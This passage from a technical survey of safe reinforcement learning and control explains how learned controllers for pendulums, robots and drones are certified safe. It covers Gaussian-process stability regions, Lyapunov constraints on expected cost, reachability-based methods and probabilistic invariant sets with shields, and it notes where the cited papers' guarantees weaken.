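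After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger than the initial one and lay inside the new controller's true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning. The new controller brought it upright far better than the initial controller did.

Both experiments simulated a system with two state variables, so the papers could compare their results with the true region, which nobody knows for a real machine. Neither paper compares its method with another learning algorithm, so the experiments show that the methods can work but not how much they improve on simpler ones.

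Related methods have run on hardware. Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes a controller's parameters through trial runs, trying only settings that a Gaussian process predicts to be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues cite earlier work that tuned a quadrotor's controller this way, but object that such controllers suit only one task and that the system has to be reset between runs. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, tuned a controller on a real inverted pendulum, but neither this test nor the quadrotor one estimated a region of attraction.

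### A confidence scale of 2

In both pendulum experiments, the agent did not use the β from the theorems. It multiplied σ by 2 throughout. For the 2016 method, the theoretical multiplier is

√(2B + 300γₙ ln³(n/δ)).

With 100 measurements, δ = 0.01 and an information capacity of only 1, this is about 480. Error bars that wide would have made learning impossible. The formula in the 2017 paper has much smaller constants, but Berkenkamp and colleagues still found it too conservative and fixed β at 2 to learn from less data.

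They acknowledge that this changes the guarantee. With β = 2, the decrease condition holds with high probability at each state separately, but the method tested in the experiments lacks the theorems' joint guarantee for all states. If the model's Gaussian assumptions are right, the true value at a given state is below the upper bound with a probability of 97.7 per cent. If the level set contained 20 parts with independent errors, all 20 bounds would hold with a probability of only 63 per cent. A broken bound would not necessarily make the pendulum fall, since V may still decrease by less than the check requires.

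This shortcut was common. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm for safe Bayesian optimisation, and its descendants. To their knowledge, every implementation had replaced the theoretical bounds with heuristics and so lost its safety guarantee. In numerical experiments, a fixed scale could lead to significant violations of the bounds even in relatively benign settings. They studied parameter tuning, but the criticism also applies to estimating regions of attraction because the error bars come from the same theory.

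Better bounds are available. One that Fiedler and colleagues derive from a 2012 thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori can be written as

β = B + (R/s)√(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where R limits the size of the noise and s² is the noise variance set in the Gaussian process. An agent can calculate the determinant from its own data, so it no longer needs the worst-case quantity γₙ. With R = s and δ = 0.01, β is always above 3, so a scale of 2 does not satisfy even this improved bound. In their experiments, a version of SafeOpt with a bound of this type performed well and stayed safe. The remedy still depends on a correct value of B.

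### The unknown norm bound

Engineers often know how heavy a load may be or how fast a force can change, but they rarely know the RKHS norm of their model's error. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that typical engineering knowledge does not currently yield a bound on this norm. A limit on the slope of g, for example, is not enough. The function |x| has a slope of at most 1, but its norm is infinite for the kernel used above, because every function with a finite norm for that kernel is smooth.

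According to *PACSBO* (2024), setting B too high may make the algorithm overly conservative, and setting it too low may lead to unsafe experiments. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) concludes that an algorithm with any fixed B has no formal safety guarantee in practice. That conclusion is too strong if the designer can justify a generous B, but Fiedler and colleagues report that SafeOpt committed significant safety violations when B was too low.

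One response is to estimate the norm from data. Tokmak and colleagues do this with statistical guarantees and prove that the resulting tuning algorithm is safe. The hardware evidence for this approach comes from their experiments on a real pendulum. Still, a finite set of measurements cannot rule out a narrow spike between them, so any such estimate needs a further assumption about the function.

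Fiedler and colleagues prefer to base safety on a known Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise. Their algorithm still uses a Gaussian process to decide which experiment would be most useful, but not to decide whether it is safe, so a badly chosen β can only waste experiments. If a measurement at xᵢ gives the value yᵢ with an error of at most E, then the true value at x lies within

E + L_g|x − xᵢ|

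of yᵢ, where L_g is the Lipschitz constant.

Such bounds need many measurements. Suppose L_g is 0.3 and E is 0.001 in the one-dimensional example. To know the next state to within 0.003, the agent needs a measurement within 0.0067 of every state. Covering the range from 0.42 to 0.91 on both sides of zero takes about 75 measurements, and a system with two state variables would need thousands. A Gaussian process can require far fewer because it relies on stronger assumptions. The Lipschitz constant may also be wrong, but an engineer can at least check it against physics or a detailed simulation.

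### Cheaper updates

Gaussian processes also become slow as data accumulate. The standard computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so 300 measurements take 216 times as much computation as 50. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements. A new measurement changes the estimate only at states within λ of it, so each update takes the same time however much data the agent has.

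The bound on the estimation error is Lλ plus a noise term that shrinks as measurements accumulate, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the estimated functions and λ sets the size of the neighbourhood over which measurements are averaged. The Lλ term never disappears, because averaging over a neighbourhood blurs the function. A smaller λ reduces the blur but leaves fewer measurements to average.

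Murali and colleagues tested their method on a simulated rover that had to explore a 40 × 40 map of Martian terrain while avoiding slopes steeper than 29 degrees. The rover finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computation without entering an unsafe square. A method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and entered one unsafe square. The paper also reports 1,979 certified states for the first method and 674 for the second, but the map has only 1,600 squares, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct squares.

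The result of each rover move is known exactly, so the rover has to learn only which squares are safe and rewarding. The pendulum's dynamics are unknown, and the estimator would have to learn them at continuous states before it could replace the Gaussian process in Berkenkamp's method.

### Getting to the most informative state

The algorithm picks the state it ranks highest for measurement, but the motor may be unable to bring the system there. Suppose the agent can push the one-dimensional system by at most 0.03 per step. If the system starts near zero and the agent pushes it outwards at every step, it gets no further than 0.34, where the natural pull towards the origin cancels the push. The agent can never measure states beyond 0.34, although the system would converge from all of them up to 1.

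Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest choosing only among states that the agent can reach safely. This is safe, but the region may stop growing early. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the agent looks for a sequence of actions that stays safe under every model consistent with the data, passes through a state where the model's uncertainty is high enough, and ends in a known safe set. It collects data along the way. When no such sequence exists, exploration ends, and the model is accurate to the chosen tolerance wherever the agent can safely go.

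The states the agent can reach also depend on how much it has learned. A better model makes it possible to certify a larger safe region, where the agent can take measurements that improve the model further. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) starts from this mutual dependence and proposes a method that seeks the largest safe region and the most accurate model together.

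A good prior model shortens the process. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) starts from a linear model that some controller can stabilise and learns only the nonlinear remainder. It combines this with Lyapunov conditions and convex optimisation.

### Grids in higher dimensions

The grid check is practical only for systems with a few state variables. Berkenkamp and colleagues measure the distance between two states by adding up the distances along each coordinate, so with q state variables the grid spacing has to be 2τ/q to keep every state within τ of a grid point. If each variable runs from −1 to 1 and τ is 0.005, two variables need 160,000 points and four need about 400 billion.

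They reply that the check does not have to run in real time, because the machine can operate under the last certified controller during the calculation. For larger systems, they suggest a grid that is fine only where the check is close to failing. This would use many fewer points, but the number could still grow exponentially with the number of variables, as with the verifiers for neural Lyapunov functions.

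### Disturbances and a shifted equilibrium

The 2017 theorems assume that the same state and action always lead to the same next state. Wind or friction that varies over time breaks this assumption, and more data will not remove the effect. A designer could allow for a disturbance of limited size by enlarging the margin. In the one-dimensional example, a disturbance of up to 0.01 per step can raise V at the next state by up to 0.02. Adding this 0.02 to the margin for the grid and the model's uncertainty would require V to fall by more than 0.048, and only states between 0.67 and 0.75 would pass. The certificate would then prove only that the system returns to the initial set, not that it settles at zero.

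Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no finite margin can cover it. Berkenkamp and colleagues cite a 2016 method by Vinogradska and colleagues that estimates regions of attraction for stochastic systems modelled as Gaussian processes but does not improve the controller.

The assumption that the origin is an equilibrium of the true system can fail even without disturbances. For example, a robot arm with an unknown load may come to rest slightly below its target. V cannot decrease at every state around the target in this case, so the initial safe set does not exist in the form the proof requires. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that one could still hope to show that the motion stays bounded under the 2016 method.

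## Methods that join the two tools

Several methods bring ideas from stability theory into constrained learning. Some use a Lyapunov function to turn the budget into a condition at each state. Others replace the budget with a requirement that the agent stay in states from which it can still avoid violations, and others compute sets in which the agent can remain with a stated probability.

### A Lyapunov function for future cost

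In their 2018 paper, Chow and colleagues give each state s of a CMDP a number V(s) that limits the expected cost still to come. V is never negative, it is zero once the run has ended, and at the starting state s₀ it is at most the budget d. A policy respects V if in every state

E[C(s, a) + V(s′)] ≤ V(s),

where E averages over the policy's action a and the next state s′. The immediate cost plus the expected next value must not exceed the present value.

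Adding up the steps shows that every such policy is feasible. The condition at s₀ gives V(s₀) ≥ E[C₀] + E[V(s₁)]. The condition at s₁ says that E[V(s₁)] is at least E[C₁] + E[V(s₂)], and so on. After n steps,

V(s₀) ≥ E[C₀ + C₁ + … + Cₙ₋₁] + E[V(sₙ)].

The last term is never negative, so the expected total cost over any number of steps is at most V(s₀), which is at most d. With discounting, V(s′) in the condition is multiplied by γ, and the same argument works.

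V(s) is in effect a separate budget for each state, like the 5 per cent limit that Chong and colleagues set at state y in Haviv's example. Once the agent has V, it can choose actions state by state, as in an ordinary Markov decision process.

### Building V from a safe policy

The method needs a feasible baseline policy π_B. The baseline's own expected future cost is a valid V, but a very strict one, because the new policy then cannot raise the expected future cost in any state. If the baseline's expected cost is zero, the new policy's must also be zero, even if the budget is 5.

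Chow and colleagues therefore add an allowance ε(s) ≥ 0 to the cost of each state and let V(s) be the expected total of cost and allowance under the baseline. A new policy then meets the condition if, in every state, its average of C(s, a) + V(s′) is at most ε(s) higher than the baseline's. To keep V(s₀) within d, the allowances have to fit into the unused budget:

Σ n(s) ε(s) ≤ d − J_C(π_B),

where n(s) is the expected number of visits to s under the baseline. A linear program finds the allowances with the largest sum.

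An allowance uses the least budget in the state the baseline visits least, so the program puts the entire allowance there. The policy then has almost no freedom elsewhere. If the baseline never visits some state, the program has no finite solution. Chow and colleagues also derive the largest equal allowance for all states, which is the unused budget divided by the expected length of a run, or (1 − γ)(d − J_C(π_B)) with discounting.

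For the cart with γ = 0.9, a budget of 2 and a baseline that always goes slowly, the equal allowance lets the first update find the best policy. The allowance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and V is 2, so a policy that goes fast with probability p meets the condition if p + 0.9 × 2 ≤ 2, or p ≤ 0.2.

Safe policy iteration computes V from the current policy, improves the reward in every state under the condition on V, and repeats with the resulting policy as the next baseline. Chow and colleagues prove that if the first policy is feasible, all later ones are too, and the reward never falls. They do not prove that the algorithm reaches the best policy, and it can stop improving before it does.

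Suppose a robot passes through two doorways in each run. Rushing through either one costs 1, and it saves one second at the first doorway and five at the second. The budget is 1 and the baseline never rushes. The equal allowance is 0.5, so the robot may rush at each doorway with probability 0.5, which saves three seconds on average. This uses the whole budget, so the next allowance is zero and the policy stops changing. The best policy rushes only at the second doorway and saves five seconds. The linear program ignores the reward when it distributes the budget, and both doorways use the same total allowance, so it might find this policy or might give the whole allowance to the first doorway, which would save one second.

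### How close the baseline must be

Chow and colleagues do prove optimality for a different allowance, one large enough to cover any difference between the baseline and the best policy π*. It is

ε*(s) = 2T C_max D(s),

where T is the longest possible run, C_max is the largest cost of a step, and D(s) is half the sum of the differences between the two policies' action probabilities in s. The theorem assumes that ε*(s) is at most (d − J_C(π_B))/T in every state, together with a second limit that can only make the requirement stricter.

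Chow and colleagues concede that this condition is hard to check without knowing π*. It would also be nearly impossible to satisfy in their own experiments. With runs of up to 200 steps, a budget of 5, a cost of 1 per collision and a baseline that never collides, D(s) can be at most 5/(2 × 200²), or about 0.00006, so two deterministic policies would have to be identical. The theorem shows that a suitable V can restore Bellman's principle of optimality to a constrained problem, but it does not explain why the practical algorithms do well.

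### Results on a grid

The test used a 25 × 25 grid on which a robot had to reach a goal by a short route. Each obstacle it hit added a cost of 1, and 5 per cent of moves went in a random direction. When the algorithms knew the transition probabilities, safe policy iteration found feasible policies with good reward at every obstacle density from 0 to 50 per cent. Four older methods, which replace the budget with stricter conditions, stayed feasible but hardly improved on the baseline. The Lagrangian method was nearly optimal in most settings but began to exceed the budget as obstacles became denser.

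Chow and colleagues then trained neural networks without a known model, on either the robot's position or an image of the map, with budgets of 1 and 5. These networks started from a random policy instead of a feasible one, so the proof did not cover the start of training. Once the algorithms found a safe policy, all later policies were safe too. The Lagrangian agents often earned less and were more likely to exceed the budget, even after an extensive search for their multiplier.

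### Continuous actions

A robot with continuous states and actions has infinitely many conditions to meet. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) proposes two ways of handling them. The first averages the conditions over sampled states and adjusts the policy's parameters to satisfy the average. With an equal allowance, this average is the same constraint as in Constrained Policy Optimization, so the method loses the advantage of a separate condition at each state.

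The second keeps the separate conditions by correcting each action just before the robot carries it out. Let a_B be the baseline's action and g the gradient of expected future cost with respect to the action. If the policy proposes a, the nearest action that meets a linear approximation of the condition is

a − max(0, (g·(a − a_B) − ε)/(g·g)) g.

For example, take a throttle with a_B = 0.2, g = 2 and ε = 0.1. A proposal of 0.5 would raise the expected future cost by 0.6, and the correction reduces it to 0.25, which raises the cost by exactly 0.1. (The formula as printed adds the correction instead of subtracting it, which would take the action further over the limit.)

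Chow and colleagues tested both Lyapunov methods on four simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In one task, a two-legged "cheetah" could exceed a speed limit on at most 50 of 200 steps. The Lyapunov methods quickly brought the cost below the budget, while the Lagrangian method's cost tended to hover around it. Correcting actions often led to faster learning and fewer violations than adjusting parameters. The comparison with Constrained Policy Optimization is weaker than it looks because they used a version without the original's line search. The results for each method also come from the best settings found in a broad search.

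In a harder test, a simulated robot had to find its way around an office using a laser scanner while keeping the energy of its collisions under a limit. The Lyapunov methods reached the goal more often than the others, but every method finished training above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, randomness and an overly strict limit. They still tested one of the policies on a real Fetch robot, which drove 500 metres through an office with people walking about. It avoided obstacles robustly and stopped several times when it could not find a clear path.

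### What V certifies when it is learned

V bounds accumulated cost but does not guarantee convergence to an equilibrium. For example, a delivery robot that circles a corridor forever without hitting anything satisfies the condition with V = 0 everywhere, yet it never comes to rest. Unlike a classical Lyapunov function, V can be zero in any state with no future cost, and it only has to fall on average, so it can rise in a single run. With discounting, V need not fall at all. The cart's V, for instance, stays at 2 no matter how often the cart goes fast.

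A total cost can serve as a classical Lyapunov function only if every state away from the equilibrium has a positive cost, but designers of constrained problems usually give most states a cost of zero.

The proof that every update is feasible assumes an exact V and a policy that meets the condition in every state, and a neural network gives neither. If the condition fails by at most e in each state, summing over the steps as before shows that the expected cost is at most V(s₀) plus e times the number of steps. An error of 0.05 per step over 200 steps could therefore add 10 to the expected cost when the budget is 5. This weaker bound still applies with function approximation, but using it requires a value of e that holds in every state, and training does not provide one. Chow and colleagues accordingly claim only "near-constraint satisfaction" and add a recovery step that ignores the reward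 whenever the policy is over budget. They also suggest training against a slightly smaller budget.

### Staying where violations are avoidable

Even when V is exact, the constraint allows some harm because the budget is above zero. For hazards such as collisions, a designer may want no violations at all from every state where that is possible. Setting the budget to zero is a poor way to achieve this, since a violation may already be inevitable from many starting states.

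Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning, an earlier method for deterministic systems, first identifies the feasible set, the states from which some policy can avoid violations forever. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability would compute this set from known dynamics. The agent maximises reward while staying inside the set, and minimises the largest future violation when it is outside.

In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) object to the goal of minimising the largest violation. Suppose one policy incurs a cost of 3 and then returns to the feasible set, while another incurs 3 and then 2 at every step forever. The largest violation is 3 in both cases, so this goal does not favour the first policy. Their method, RESPO, instead minimises the discounted total cost outside the feasible set.

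For deterministic systems, Ganai and colleagues prove that the best policy under this rule returns to the feasible set whenever a way back exists, provided γ is close enough to 1. If the way back has an immediate cost of 10 and staying outside has a cost of 1 per step, then staying outside forever has a total discounted cost of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.8 that total is 5, which is less than 10, so the agent never returns. It returns only if γ is above 0.9.

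Random disturbances blur the boundary of the feasible set, because from most states there may be some chance of a violation. RESPO therefore uses φ*(s), the probability that the safest policy will ever violate the constraint from s. The agent maximises

(1 − φ*(s)) J(s) − φ*(s) J_C(s),

averaged over starting states, where J(s) and J_C(s) are the expected discounted reward and cost from s. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces zero cost in so far as s is feasible. Dividing the combined objective by 1 − φ* shows that each unit of cost has a price of

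λ + φ*/(1 − φ*).

The penalty weight is λ where violations are avoidable and λ + 1 where φ* is one half, and it grows without limit as a violation becomes certain.

"Safest" here means the lowest expected cost, which may not mean the lowest chance of a violation. A policy with a 50 per cent chance of a violation with a cost of 1 counts as safer than one with a 10 per cent chance of a violation with a cost of 10.

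### Tests with robots and drones

Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with seven constrained methods on six simulated tasks, including the button and goal tasks from Safety Gym. RESPO generally achieved the highest reward of the constrained methods while keeping violations low, and it had no violations in the cheetah task. Any constrained method that achieved more reward than RESPO on a task had several times as many violations. On the button task, for instance, the earlier reachability method achieved slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations.

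Two further tests examined parts of the method separately. PPO with a multiplier and a cost limit of zero had few violations but gained almost no reward. The earlier reachability method had very high total costs, even with RESPO's estimate of φ*. Both the estimate and the switch to total cost therefore seem to matter.

In another experiment, two drones had to fly through a tunnel one at a time. They had to avoid the walls, keep at least 0.5 metres apart and, if possible, stay within 0.8 metres of each other to communicate. With RESPO, they never touched a wall and almost always kept the minimum distance. They went out of communication range in the middle of the flight, when one drone had to wait for the other. With the other methods in this test, the drones hit the walls.

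### What a learned feasible set loses

The agent has to learn φ* during training. RESPO estimates it with a network p(s), whose training target is 1 in states that violate the constraint and γp(s′) in all others. The discount factor γ makes the learning converge, but it also makes p understate the probability of distant violations, as happens with a discounted failure cost.

The estimate p also has to describe the safest policy, although the data come from the policy in training. Ganai and colleagues handle this with separate learning rates. The estimates of reward and cost change fastest, followed by the policy, then p, and last the multiplier. In their tests, a faster p reflected the risks of the current policy, which can be higher than necessary. A slower p left time for the multiplier to become very large. Because costs can't be negative and the limit is zero, updates can't lower the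 multiplier again. Both changes to p made the agent overcautious and reduced its reward.

Ganai and colleagues prove that RESPO converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy, given finitely many states and actions and assumptions about the learning rates and the smoothness of the networks. The guarantee of staying safe forever inside the feasible set doesn't carry over to the learned set. The network may assign a low risk to a state from which a violation is inevitable, and testing can't rule this out. Even 1,000 runs without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of up to 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The method also doesn't limit violations during training, which Ganai and colleagues leave as an open problem.

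### Invariant sets with a stated probability

A probabilistic controlled invariant set gives an explicit bound, ε, on the remaining risk. From every state in the set, some policy keeps the system inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. If the set is bounded, a trajectory that stays inside for those steps is bounded too, but it need not converge.

When the transition probabilities are known, a backward calculation finds the largest set of this kind. Start with all safe states as the candidate set. Let p_N(s) be 1 inside the set and 0 outside, and work backwards from step N with

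p_j(s) = max over a of E[p_{j+1}(s′)]

for states inside the set, and p_j(s) = 0 elsewhere. The result p₀(s) is the highest achievable probability of staying inside for all N steps. Remove every state where it is below 1 − ε, and repeat with the smaller set until there is nothing left to remove.

The repetition is necessary because each removal can make other states unsafe. Suppose a robot on a platform can be at the centre, on a slope or at the edge. From the centre it falls with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays. From the slope it slides to the centre or the edge with equal probability. At the edge it falls with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays. With N = 1 and ε = 0.05, the first round removes only the edge. The robot then has only a 0.5 probability of moving from the slope to a state still in the set, so the second round removes the slope too, leaving only the centre.

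The guarantee weakens over longer periods. With N = 10 and ε = 0.01, a run of 1,000 steps consists of 100 ten-step blocks, so the guaranteed probability of staying inside throughout is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

### Computing the set from data

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, carry out this calculation without knowing the transition probabilities. They assume a linear Markov decision process, in which

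P(s′ | s, a) = Σ ψᵢ(s, a) νᵢ(s′).

The m features ψᵢ are known functions and the νᵢ are unknown. In the simplest case, the features are non-negative and add up to 1. The next state then comes from one of m unknown distributions, and the features give the probability of each.

Under this assumption, the expected value of any function of the next state is a weighted sum of the features. Each backward step therefore needs only m weights, which least squares can estimate from recorded transitions. Hashimoto and colleagues subtract a margin for the uncertainty of the estimate and use the resulting lower bound in place of the true expectation. The margin is larger for states and actions unlike those in the data. For a given candidate set, the confidence that every state passing the test meets the requirement is at least η. The proof uses separate data for each of the N steps.

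This guarantee allows for function approximation, but it holds only if the features represent the transitions exactly. The assumption is strong because the distributions νᵢ do not depend on the current state. No finite number of features can describe a deterministic system such as x_next = 0.9x + 0.1x³, in which every state has a different successor. Hashimoto and colleagues present the linear model as a compromise rather than a claim about real machines. They mention methods that learn the features, but the confidence margin does not account for small errors in the features.

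Continuous states also require a grid. Each backward step loses another m L_ψ τ, where m is the number of features, τ is the grid spacing and L_ψ limits how fast the features can change. After N steps, the set is empty unless N m L_ψ τ is at most ε, even with unlimited data. With N = 10, m = 20, L_ψ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the spacing must be at most 0.00025, which means 16 million grid points for two state variables between 0 and 1.

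### Certifying the set and using it as a shield

The confidence η applies to a set chosen before looking at the data. The search uses the data to decide which states to keep, so it tends to keep states that look safe by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore search with one dataset and test the resulting set once on an independent one. If the test removes no state, they accept the set.

The proven guarantee is that, with probability at least η, a set either fails the test or is valid. If a search produced 100 invalid sets and η were 0.95, about five could therefore pass. Errors can also accumulate as the agent enlarges its set. With η = 0.99, the guaranteed probability that ten successive acceptances are all correct is only 90 per cent.

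An accepted set can protect any learning algorithm through a shield, a filter between the algorithm and the machine. If the algorithm proposes an action that the certificate covers, the machine carries it out. Otherwise the shield substitutes a covered action, for example the one with the highest estimated reward. The shield resembles the backup policy of Berkenkamp and colleagues and also needs a safe set to start from. A new set replaces the old one only if it passes the test and contains the old one.

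The shield is simplest for N = 1. For longer horizons, a single step can use up the whole allowance ε, so an action may be acceptable only if particular actions follow it. The algorithm must therefore follow a compatible plan for the remaining steps, because picking freely from the covered actions at every step could use that allowance several times over. Certification also requires runs from fresh starting states under a fixed policy, and the learning algorithm must not use the data from these runs.
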